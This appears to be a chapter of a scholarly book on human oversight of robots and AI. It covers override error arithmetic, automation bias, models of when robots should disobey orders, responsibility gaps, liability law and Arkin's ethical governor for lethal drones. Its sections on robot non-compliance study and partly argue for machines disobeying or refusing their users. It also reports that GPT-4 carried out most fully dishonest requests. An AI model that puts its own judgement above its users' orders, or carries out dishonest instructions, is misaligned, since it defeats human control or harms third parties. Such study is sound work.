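Palme doubted that better programming would solve the problem, because each special case makes the software more complicated and introduces new mistakes. He had seen a man open a door with a keycard, drop the card and bend down for it while the door closed in front of him. The system had already recorded him as on the other side and would not let him through. A programmer could add a rule for dropped cards, but nobody can anticipate every case of this kind.

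Palme suggested two ways for drivers like Mary to get past the lock. Some locks already had an override button, and a driver who used it had to report and explain this or lose her licence. Alternatively, the emergency service could send a code that released the lock. In Palme's story, the code would have helped only if the car had a better connection than the couple's phone. The button would have worked, and having to explain its use discourages drivers who just want to get home from the pub.

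In Palme's example, Mary knows about the heart attack, which the lock cannot detect. Moor's drivers, by contrast, have no useful information that the car lacks, and they react more slowly. As at the warehouse crossing, people can usefully overrule a machine only if they have information it lacks and time to use it.

Kuflik reserved background oversight for people, including the power to revoke a machine's authority. This is a weaker requirement than the maxim that Moor rejected. For example, a city could forbid passengers from touching the controls of a driverless taxi and still suspend the fleet after a month of poor performance.

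This requires less of the passenger but a lot of the city. The city needs records that would reveal a decline, people who understand driving well enough to interpret them, and another way for people to travel when the taxis stop. Kuflik warned that people become more fallible if they rely on computers so heavily that they lose touch with the experience behind the original programming. A city in which nobody under forty could drive might keep the legal right to suspend its taxis but hardly ever be able to use it.

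### When an override reduces errors

Whether an override helps in a particular case depends partly on how often the machine and the human make mistakes. Suppose a machine gets 1 per cent of 10,000 decisions wrong, and a human working alone would get 3 per cent wrong. The machine would make 100 errors and the human 300.

If a human supervisor reviews the machine's decisions and catches 40 per cent of its 100 errors, 60 remain. She also upholds 98 per cent of its 9,900 correct decisions but wrongly reverses the other 2 per cent, which adds 198 errors. The total is 258, fewer than the human makes alone but more than twice as many as the machine makes alone.

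More generally, let *e* be the machine's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the supervisor catches, and *w* the share of its correct decisions that she wrongly reverses. The override reduces the number of errors only if the errors she adds are fewer than the errors she removes:

(1 − *e*)*w* < *ec*, or *w* < *ec*/(1 − *e*).

With the figures above, *w* must stay below about 0.4 per cent, or roughly one wrongful reversal in 250 correct decisions. If the machine improves until it errs only once in a thousand decisions and the supervisor still catches 40 per cent of its errors, the limit falls to about 0.04 per cent. As the machine improves, the supervisor therefore has to be more restrained in overruling it, while she sees fewer errors from which to learn to recognise them.

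Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. If each error she catches would have done ten times as much harm as each error she adds, removing 40 errors prevents 400 units of harm, while the 198 new ones cause 198. The override then reduces total harm even with a wrongful reversal rate of 2 per cent. The harm prevented would equal the harm added if the errors she caught were about five times as harmful as the ones she added.

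Overruling a robot is often more dangerous in one direction than the other. If the home robot has decided to wait and a neighbour makes it call an ambulance, the worst result is usually a wasted journey. If it has decided to call and the neighbour cancels, the woman may die. Designers could let anyone in the flat summon help with one word but require more from anyone who wants to cancel it. That rule would be sensible for neighbours but is much less obviously right for the woman herself, who may be entitled to refuse an ambulance even when refusing is bad for her health. If she is, cancelling the call would not be an error, so somebody has to decide what counts as an error before the harms can be compared.

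It also helps if the supervisor reviews only the decisions most likely to be wrong. Suppose the machine marks 500 of its 10,000 decisions as doubtful, and 60 of its 100 errors are among them. If the same supervisor reviewed only those 500, she would catch 24 errors and wrongly reverse about 9 correct decisions. Total errors would fall from 100 to about 85. Her skill hasn't changed, but about one in eight of the decisions she reviews is now wrong, instead of one in a hundred. This depends on the machine marking the right decisions as doubtful, and nobody would review the 40 errors it didn't mark.

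### What happens to people who supervise machines

In the calculation, the supervisor's abilities stay constant, but real people's abilities vary. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) already described a growing class of jobs whose holders had "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

One result is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people perform a simulated flying task, some with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid and others without it. People with the aid did worse at monitoring than those without it. They missed events when the aid failed to alert them, and they followed its wrong recommendations even when their training and accurate instruments contradicted it.

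Experts also follow wrong suggestions from machines. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20 per cent when it was wrong. The very experienced group dropped from about 82 to about 45 per cent. It is therefore not especially pessimistic to assume that a supervisor catches 40 per cent of a machine's errors.

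People who supervise a machine may lose skill as well as attention. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out possible growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the difference. But if the doctors had come to rely on the AI, they would have been less able to do a supervisor's main task of noticing its mistakes.

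These studies looked at people working at screens rather than with robots. Someone supervising a robot may have the advantage of seeing it drive towards a wall, but the supervisor of a fleet of delivery robots sits at a screen, as the radiologists did.

An interface can also weaken the sense of responsibility meant to keep a supervisor alert. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* introduces the idea of a "moral buffer", a psychological distance that lets people separate themselves from what they do with a harmful system. The problem gets worse when they see the interface as a legitimate authority. A guard employed to decide whether to eject visitors may click "confirm" beside a robot's recommendation and feel that he is only passing on the robot's decision.

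Designers can respond by keeping the person busy. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) compares two ways of dividing the driving between person and car. Under traded control, the car drives by itself until it hands control back or the driver takes over. Under shared control, both steer at once, and the driver feels the car's steering as forces on the wheel. Shared control keeps the driver's hands and attention on the road, but it gives up much of the convenience of automation, and the driver can still steer the car the wrong way. The three engineers disagreed about which was more promising, but eventually agreed that traded control works better in simple surroundings and shared control in moderately complex ones.

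Another response is to be stricter about which machines people install. *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* argues that, apart from special circumstances, nobody should use algorithmic tools for high-stakes decisions unless the tools are significantly better than humans at that kind of decision. Because operators become complacent, a mediocre machine with a human supervisor may perform no better in practice than the machine alone. This advice contradicts the common view that having a supervisor justifies using a machine that isn't good enough to work alone.

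In a 2022 article, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, the legal and policy scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribed human oversight and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. In his view, these policies do harm because they make faulty systems look safe and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to the front-line worker who failed to intervene. Green proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, then produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and then submit both to public review.

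Green was writing about governments, but a hospital could apply the same test to a robot that delivers medicines. Under safe conditions, it could add fifty deliberate errors to an ordinary week's deliveries and count how many the nurses stopped. If they stopped only six, the hospital would know that its override rarely worked in practice. Green's proposal still relies on human judgement, but it moves much of the work from a tired person with seconds to react to an institution with months, which is close to what Kuflik wanted people to keep.

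Supervisors can also trust machines too little, as the Tupolev's crew did over Überlingen when they descended despite their collision warning system's instruction to climb. Training people to be more suspicious would raise the share of errors they catch, but it would probably also raise the share of correct decisions they reverse. If the machine is very accurate, the harm from those reversals can easily outweigh the benefit of catching more errors.

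### Control without a hand on the switch

A person with an override may control very little, so control must consist of something else. The phrase "meaningful human control" came from the debate about autonomous weapons, in which almost everybody wanted such control but few people had defined it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, a 2018 article by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, proposes two conditions for it.

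The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts of its surroundings, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons or facts were different. The tracing condition requires that at least one person to whom the system's actions can be traced, in its design or use, understands both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for its effects.

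The home robot would obviously fail to track if it called an ambulance whenever it heard a plate break. It could also fail while working as designed, if the manufacturer earned a fee for each emergency call and had tuned the robot to make more of them. The robot would then be responding to the manufacturer's commercial reasons instead of the woman's need for help.

Tracing might fail in the same flat even if everyone is honest. Perhaps the daughter chose the settings without realising that the robot cannot see behind the sofa. The engineers knew this but assumed the installer would explain it, and the installer had never read the manual. Each of them had some influence over the robot, but nobody both understood its limits and took responsibility for using it in that room.

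Neither condition requires anyone to be able to stop the machine at the last moment. Users can't veto an airbag, but it can meet both conditions if it goes off in the right crashes and competent engineers are accountable for it. A guard with a stop button may have no meaningful control if he gets two seconds' warning and doesn't know what the robot is reacting to. On this account, as on Moor's, an override is therefore sometimes unnecessary. The account also explains why a nominal override reassures people more than it should.

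The weak point of the tracking condition is the phrase "relevant reasons". The mother wants to be left alone unless she is dying, and the daughter wants an ambulance for every fall. A robot that tracks the daughter's reasons perfectly is under somebody's meaningful control, but the mother may feel that it is not under hers. To apply the condition, people must already know whose reasons should count, which is a question about who had the standing to delegate.

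### Whether a robot may refuse an order

A robot can also overrule a human by refusing an order. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, give two examples. A driverless car should defer to its owner when she takes over because it is going too fast in the snow, but it should not let a child accidentally switch on manual driving.

They built a mathematical model to find out what is lost when a robot obeys a human. In the model, the two share the goal of satisfying the human's preferences, but only the human knows what those preferences are. Each possible action *a* has measurable features φ(*a*), such as how long it takes and how much noise it makes. The human's preferences are a list of weights θ, one for each feature, and the value of an action to her is the weighted sum θ·φ(*a*). At every step she gives an order, and the robot chooses whether to follow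 it.

The human sometimes makes mistakes. The probability that she orders an action *a* is proportional to exp(θ·φ(*a*)/β), so she orders better actions more often. When β is close to zero, she almost always orders the best action, and when β is very large, her orders are nearly random.

Milli and colleagues measure obedience as the probability that the robot does what she ordered. They measure what she gains from the robot's independence as the autonomy advantage, the average difference in value between what the robot does and what she ordered:

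Δ = E[θ·φ(robot's action) − θ·φ(ordered action)].

A robot that always obeys has no advantage over the orders a person gives it, so to do better than those orders it must sometimes disobey. The best possible robot works out the person's likely preferences from all their orders so far and acts on them. On average, it provably never does worse than a blindly obedient robot, and it matches the obedient robot throughout only if the person never makes a mistake.

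If an owner asks for tea without sugar on two hundred mornings and then one day asks for sugar, she may have changed her mind or misspoken. A robot that has learned how often she misspeaks can sometimes guess correctly that she did. The more erratic she is, the more the robot can eventually benefit her by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn what she wants, because her orders are less reliable evidence. After enough orders, the best robot obeys an order only when it is the best choice.

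This result depends on the robot having the right model of her. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, Milli and colleagues gave some robots too few features and others too many. Robots with irrelevant extra features were more obedient than they should have been, but eventually gained as much as possible for the human. Robots with missing features disobeyed too often, and could do worse than if they had followed orders.

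For example, suppose the woman who has fallen tells the robot not to call an ambulance because the last one brought all her neighbours out to stare, and the robot's model accounts for pain, danger and cost but not embarrassment. No weighting of those features would explain her order, so the robot will conclude that she has made a mistake, but its model has left out what she cares about.

Milli and colleagues suggest a safeguard in which the robot begins by obeying every order, for ten rounds in their simulations, while checking whether it would have followed each one if that order were all it knew about the person. With a particular method of estimating preferences, a robot with an adequate model of them would nearly always have followed the orders. If it would often have disobeyed, its model probably lacks something, and it should go on obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually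 decide intelligently when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

The mathematics is sound, but the model omits one possible reason to obey. It treats an order only as evidence of what the human wants, and assumes she doesn't care whether the robot follows her instructions or improves on them. But a woman who orders her own furniture moved to a silly place may want it there because she chose it, in which case her order is part of what makes moving it right. Adding a feature for "doing as she asked" would capture some of this, though simulations can't determine how much weight it deserves.

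The model also contains only one human, although many orders affect other people. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) considers a wider range of refusals. A robot guide dog won't cross on a green light because a driver is running the red. A nursing robot sets aside a request for water to help a patient whose heart is stopping. A robot refuses to bring beer to an alcoholic, and a cleaning robot ignores a spill because another robot is due to mop it up later.

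They argue that a machine that refuses must justify its refusal, and that people should be able to overrule some refusals and not others:

| Reason for refusing | May the user overrule it? |
|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No |
| It is unsafe for the user | Yes |
| It is unsafe for the surroundings, including other people | No |
| It is unsafe for the machine | In an emergency |
| It is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
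| It is inefficient | In an emergency |

A user who overrules the machine must have the authority to do so and must accept liability for the consequences. The distinction between the user and other people is the most useful part of this scheme, because a user may accept a risk to herself, but a worker beside an industrial robot has not agreed to the risk its operator wants to take.

The scheme is only a proposal, and parts of it conflict. Slavkovik and colleagues say that nobody should be able to overrule the guide dog, because crossing would cause serious harm, yet their table lets users overrule refusals that protect only themselves. The guide dog may be an exception because a blind pedestrian who repeats her order cannot see the speeding car, and so is not knowingly accepting the risk. This suggests that an override should depend on what the user knows as well as on who is in danger.

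Letting users overrule ethical and legal refusals is harder to defend. Suppose an assistant refuses to send fraudulent emails to a list of people. If its user can override the refusal by accepting liability, the victims still lose their savings without having agreed to anything. Slavkovik and colleagues reason that machines are tools which extend a person's will. But the fraud harms others as surely as a swinging robot arm does, so their own rule about other people ought to take precedence. That rule would still let a passenger order an illegal U-turn on an empty street to reach a hospital.

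They also imagine a car that refuses to let people drive at night after too many accidents in which a human had taken control. This car would put Moor's counterexample into practice, and the evidence would have the same problem, since drivers may have taken over on the worst nights. As with TCAS, the refusal would follow a rule people had made, since someone had to decide how many accidents were too many.

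## Who is responsible for what a robot decides

The people who set the rules a machine follows are the obvious ones to answer for what it does, but a robot that learns may follow rules nobody set. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, imagined an advanced version of Sony's robot dog Aibo that could change its walking style to improve its performance. It learns by experimenting that its battery lasts longer when it gallops. One day it runs into a small child and injures him. Matthias asked whether the manufacturer, the parents who had switched the dog on, or nobody was responsible.

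People already accept that nobody is to blame for some accidents. In another of Matthias's examples, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle across Mars in a sandstorm, with a twenty-minute radio delay, and loses it in a hole. Society accepts the loss. The dog's gallop seems different because the dog chose to gallop. A responsibility gap is a harm for which someone seems to deserve blame, although no person meets the conditions for blame.

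### Why there may be nobody to blame

Matthias thought the operator of an ordinary machine is responsible for the results as long as the machine behaves as its manual describes, because knowing what it will do gives her control over it. For example, if a candle burns a house down, the person who lit it is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. But no manual can describe what a learning robot will do after a year in somebody's flat.

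Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argued along similar lines that armies should not use weapons for whose killings nobody could answer. Put together, the two arguments run as follows:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if he or she had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. The people who make and program a learning robot lack enough control over its decisions and cannot foresee them.
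3. So do the people who own, use or supervise it.
4. The robot itself cannot deserve blame.
5. Nobody, therefore, deserves blame for some of the harm that learning robots do.

Matthias defended premise 2 by describing how programmers have lost control. A conventional programmer writes every instruction and can find any mistake. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, which nobody can read as rules. A robot that learns by trial and error in people's homes has to make some errors to improve, so its maker must permit them. For premise 3, he pointed out that people often use such machines because the machines are faster or better informed than any supervisor. One example is the computer that controls sixteen lifts in a ninety-storey tower.

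Sparrow defended premise 4 by asking how anyone could punish a machine. People could dock any wages it earned, lock it up or destroy it. He argued that none of this would be punishment unless the machine suffered in such a way that people who later found it innocent would feel they had seriously wronged it. No robot that existed or was being designed came close to suffering in this way.

### How much a maker has to foresee

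Premise 2 depends on what the maker has to foresee. The dog's engineers knew that a robot free to change its gait might learn to move faster, and that some of its owners had toddlers. They could not have predicted that it would gallop into this child on this afternoon. But if they sold 100,000 dogs and each had a one in 20,000 chance of injuring a child in a year, they should have expected about five injuries a year.

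Matthias considered such statistics and dismissed them because they can't rule out errors. But people don't normally need that much foresight to deserve blame. A driver who speeds past a school and hits a child is to blame even though he could not have known which child would run out. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) likewise argues that someone who knowingly uses a dangerous device that acts at random is responsible for the harm it does.

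Premise 2 is therefore false in the case of the galloping dog, because its makers could have limited its speed. The case is harder when nobody foresaw the kind of harm. Suppose the company limits the speed and tests the dog carefully with hundreds of families. The dog then learns that if it whines at the top of the stairs, a child will carry it down to its charger. One day, a child falls while carrying it. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen this, the engineers did nothing wrong, and premise 2 is true of them.

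Some people reply that robots are no worse in this respect than other complicated products. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, contributing to three deaths. The causes included software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and a poor response to earlier accident reports. Each person's mistake might not have been fatal without the others, a situation philosophers call the problem of many hands.

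According to this reply, premises 2 and 3 are false for most real accidents, because several people each had some control and could have acted differently. This explains why blame can be hard to divide even when there is plenty of it. The reply doesn't help with the whining dog, where many people contributed but all were reasonably careful, so no one is to blame even when their contributions are added together.

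### People who answer for a robot as leaders do

Nyholm mainly denies premise 3. He accepts that a driverless car is a limited kind of agent, because it pursues goals, represents its surroundings and follows rules. But people give the car its goals, supervise it and can stop or change it, so he thinks it acts as the junior partner in a collaboration. He compares it to a child who robs a bank with an adult. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult planned the robbery and directs it, so the adult is responsible.

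To work out who is responsible for a robot's decisions, Nyholm would ask who can start or stop the robot, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to monitor it, and who understands roughly how it works. These can be different people. A passenger chooses where a driverless car goes, while the manufacturer determines how it drives and sends it new software. Nyholm leaves open how they should divide the responsibility.

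His account works well for the galloping dog and partly for the whining one. The company could not have prevented the first fall, but if it monitors its robots and can update them, it is responsible for preventing the second. Google took on this kind of duty after one of its test cars hit a bus in California in February 2016. It admitted "some responsibility" and promised to make the software better at predicting what large vehicles would do. Nyholm concedes that there could be a real gap in responsibility if people could no longer stop or update a robot.

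In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens deny premise 1. They propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing agrees in advance to answer for whatever a robot does, even if that agreement is her only connection with the harm. The head of the toy company, for example, could promise to explain every injury to the family, pay for treatment, and resign if there were too many injuries.

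Such a promise would hold even in the case of the whining dog, because it doesn't depend on foresight. It also partly answers Sparrow's worry that it would be unfair to blame an officer for things outside his control, since this officer has volunteered. But the promise only gives him duties and doesn't make him guilty. A man who agrees to take the blame for his brother's crimes does not become a criminal. In the same way, a careful executive who agrees in advance to take the blame for whatever a robot does is not guilty of injuring a child if the robot injures one.

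The philosopher John Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist but denies that they are always bad. In a 2022 article on tragic choices, he argued that in some decisions people wrong somebody whatever they choose, and bear a heavy burden afterwards. Handing a few of these decisions to machines may be a reasonable way to spare people that burden. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that a gap need not arise, and need not be a problem if it does.

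Danaher's defence would fit a rescue robot that can reach only one of two trapped people, but it doesn't fit either dog, because saving battery power at the expense of a child's safety is not a tragic choice. He had himself pointed out in 2016 that people who have suffered harm usually want someone punished, and that robots may leave them with no suitable person to punish. He called this the retribution gap. A family may find it hard to accept that nobody wronged their child when a machine plainly harmed her.

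Even when nobody could have foreseen the harm a robot caused, somebody can have promised to answer for it, and somebody can have a duty to stop it from happening again. Neither the promise nor the duty makes anyone guilty of the first injury. Such cases should be rare, because an engineer who releases a robot knowing that she has no idea what it might learn has taken a risk for which she can deserve blame.

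### When the nearest person takes the blame

Public anger can also fall on someone who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person closest to an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

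On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was at the wheel and was supposed to take over if needed. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash, the car's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, and had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier.

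The investigators found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber's risk assessment, its supervision of operators and its failure to deal with the complacency that automation produces. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash, and in 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge gave her three years' supervised probation.

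Vasquez, who was prosecuted, bore some of the responsibility, since the investigators thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But people who monitor a reliable machine for hours predictably stop paying attention. Uber's managers had decided to make one such person the main protection against the software's mistakes, and none of them were prosecuted.

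Nyholm's account could encourage the same result. After a Tesla on autopilot hit a lorry in May 2016, killing the man in the car, the company said that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Nyholm thinks it makes sense to hold a driver in this supervising role responsible. That is fair only if the driver could realistically have intervened. Otherwise a company could avoid responsibility for almost any robot by assigning someone to supervise it.

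### What delegation does to the person who delegates

The engineer Mary Cummings argued in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006) that machines also change how responsible people feel, because an interface can act as a moral buffer between them and the harm they do.

One of Cummings's examples was APACHE, a hospital system that estimates when further treatment of a patient would be futile. Its designers intended it for doctors to consult. Cummings feared that after many accurate predictions, overworked staff would follow it routinely and could tell themselves that the computer had decided to turn off life support. To support this concern, she cited Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which people who could see the victim refused more often to give what they believed were electric shocks. She also cited interviews with 29 computer science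 students, which suggested that even people who understood computers held the machines partly responsible for errors.

None of this measured the effect of a moral buffer directly. But Cummings reported an experiment from 2000 in which people using a flight simulator showed less automation bias and performed better overall when they knew they would have to justify their performance. Holding supervisors to account is therefore useful, provided they have enough time and information to do better.

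*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people behave worse when a machine acts for them. In the first study, 597 Americans saw ten rolls of a die on a screen. The researchers randomly assigned them to report the rolls themselves or to use one of three ways of instructing a simple program to do it. Participants earned one cent for each point reported, so honest reports paid 35 cents and reporting ten sixes paid 60.

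| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each result | 95% |
| A program following rules | Specified what to report for each number | About 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Chose an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of past reports | About 50% |
| A program given a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

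In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

The dial's design exaggerates the last result. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so people choosing at random would have appeared honest about 14 per cent of the time. But random choices would also have put only about 14 per cent of people at maximum profit, and the actual share was at least about twice that. The main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues analysed the reported rolls instead of classifying people as honest or dishonest.

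Their explanation is that setting a goal lets people profit from cheating without having to say, even to themselves, how the machine should cheat. Setting a goal this way is an extreme form of open delegation, which leaves a machine to work out the means. This matters for premise 1 of the argument about responsibility gaps, because people can deliberately avoid foreseeing a harm. A shop manager who tells a robot guard to cut thefts by half, and takes care not to ask how, should not escape blame when the robot starts following teenagers around.

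In later studies, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a human or a large language model. In the die game, they requested about as much cheating from the model as from the human. In a tax game, where undeclared income reduced a donation to the Red Cross, they asked machines to declare 82.9 per cent of their income, slightly less than the 85 per cent they asked human agents to declare.

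According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's research summary, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, human agents carried out 42 per cent of fully dishonest requests in the die game, compared with 93 per cent for GPT-4. In the tax game, the figures were 26 and 61 per cent. Many humans refused even though they would have earned a bonus for complying. The most effective way to reduce dishonesty was to add an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions, but the ban had to name the particular kind of cheating.

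The successors to the four language models tested may comply more or less often. No robot took part, and the sums were tiny. Delegation also does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports the opposite effect in a game where a group must avert a shared loss. The safest conclusion is that people who give a machine a vague, profitable goal have an easier excuse and no longer have a human subordinate who might refuse.

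### Paying for harm without blaming anyone

Matthias mostly treated moral responsibility and legal liability as one problem, which makes the gap look wider than it is. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for a loss, and the law can impose it on people who did nothing wrong. Nyholm describes a proposal by Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin to make all users of driverless cars pay for crashes through a tax or compulsory insurance, because users whose cars hit someone were only unluckier than the rest. This would compensate victims without finding anyone at fault, but it would not help a family that wanted someone to blame.

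In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to study, among other options, eventually giving the most sophisticated robots legal status as "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they caused. Ganado Advocates' *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026) notes that the Parliament's resolution on robotics found ordinary liability rules inadequate for robots that learn from their own experience.

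Legal personhood for robots has a precedent in companies, which are legal persons and can owe money without having feelings. But in April 2018, more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter against the idea, arguing that it overestimated what robots could do and that existing models of legal personality did not fit them. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant had already warned that people could use such a status to shield themselves from liability. A robot owns only what somebody gives it, so a manufacturer could put very little in its account and leave victims to sue the machine. If the law required a large enough fund or insurance policy, victims would get their money, but the law could just as well require the manufacturer or owner to insure the robot directly.

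An expert group appointed by the Commission concluded in 2019 that robots did not need legal personality, and the Commission never proposed it. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI liability directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove that someone's fault had caused an AI system to harm them. According to Ganado Advocates, the Commission formally withdrew the draft in the second half of 2025, amid wider concern about over-regulation. The debate has since resumed. In October 2026 Jahangir (2026) discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, and Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were divided over bringing such rules back.

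The European Union replaced its 1985 rules on defective products with a new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. That date is also the deadline for member states to write the directive into national law. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* found in June 2026 that ten member states had published draft laws and only Hungary had adopted one.

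The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains the main changes. Software, including AI, counts as a product. The injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and, if the company refuses, may presume that the product was defective. The company can no longer escape liability by showing that a defect arose after the sale if software or updates under its control caused it.

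These rules apply well to a robot dog bought under the new regime. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) notes that courts assessing a defect must consider a product's ability to keep learning after people start using it. The parents would have to show that the dog was less safe than people are entitled to expect, which should not be difficult if it runs into toddlers. They would not have to show that any engineer could have predicted this behaviour. The same test could apply to the whining dog, though a court might find it harder to decide how safe people were entitled to expect it to be, since nobody knew it could coax children downstairs.

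The directive does not cover some losses. In another of Matthias's examples, a learning lift strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and lost personal data. A missed business deal is none of these, so the executive or his company would have to rely on a contract or national law. Britain is further behind. The Law Commission proposed in October 2026 to bring software and AI under the country's strict product liability rules, but its consultation runs until January 2027 and it expects to report late that year.

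## Robots that may use force

In 2006, Arkin asked what authority people would delegate to robots, using lethal force and crowd control as his examples. In both cases, whoever sends the robot intends it to hurt people or make them move, and those people have not consented.

Arkin was studying lethal force for the US Army. In Georgia Tech's *From the Battlefield to the Bedroom*, he asked whether a robot could "pull the trigger on its own", and whether robots that strictly followed the laws of war might be more humane than soldiers. A robot that fires on its own is an autonomous weapon if it selects and attacks targets without a human choosing or approving each one. A drone whose pilot picks every target from a control room is not autonomous in this sense, even if it flies itself to the battlefield.

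### Arkin's case for robot soldiers

Arkin begins his argument in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) with how soldiers behave, citing a US Army survey of soldiers and marines who had served in Iraq. About a tenth reported hitting or kicking non-combatants or damaging their property unnecessarily. Only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect, and 17 per cent thought troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. Very angry troops were about twice as likely as calmer ones to mistreat people.

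Arkin thought robots could avoid much of this. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target, even if the enemy then destroys it. Its designers can leave out fear and anger. It may have better sensors than human eyes and ears, and it may combine information from many sources faster than a person could. It may also record and report crimes that soldiers commit.

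He also hoped that robots would avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. His example was the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The crew thought the aircraft was diving towards them, although the ship's combat system showed it climbing.

Arkin thought that if robots obeyed the laws of war better than human soldiers do, there might even be a moral duty to use them, though he did not expect robots to behave perfectly.

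The survey shows that the human standard is low, but it gives no evidence about whether robots would meet it. Some of the advantages don't require autonomy. The operator of a remotely controlled robot can use the same sensors, and can also wait before using force because that robot has no life to lose either. Autonomy mainly adds speed and removes the influence of the operator's anger.

A robot that feels no anger can still kill civilians on the orders of an angry commander. Arkin's list of reasons why armies kill civilians includes revenge, but also ethnic cleansing, punishment and looting, which leaders may order as policy. He also cited a claim that only 15 per cent of the American soldiers interviewed in one Second World War study had fired at the enemy. Historians have questioned that figure, but if many people are reluctant to kill, replacing them with robots makes an army more effective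 in combat and also removes a restraint on killing.

### How the ethical governor checks an attack

Arkin's answer to unlawful orders and mistakes was an "ethical governor", named after the device that James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. It is a program placed between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out. His laboratory built a prototype that worked roughly as follows:

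1. The robot's sensors classify a possible target, for example as an enemy vehicle, and give the classification a certainty, λ. Officers have set a minimum certainty, τ, before the mission.
2. The program turns the available information into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark".
3. It compares these statements with prohibitions from the laws of war and from the orders for the mission. A single violation blocks the attack.
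4. It checks whether the orders positively require an attack on this kind of target. If they don't, the robot holds its fire.
5. It estimates the harm to civilians and their property, *D*, and compares it with a limit, *L*(*m*), that depends on the military importance of the target, *m*.

The robot may therefore fire only if λ ≥ τ, no prohibition applies, at least one order to attack applies, and *D* ≤ *L*(*m*). In the prototype, a target's importance ran from 1 to 5. Level 1 justified no harm to civilians, and level 5 justified even "high" harm. The researchers made up these limits for testing.

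In one simulation, an armed drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral. The governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, a convoy stood near a hospital, a block of flats and a parked taxi. The governor found a place where a 500-pound bomb would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

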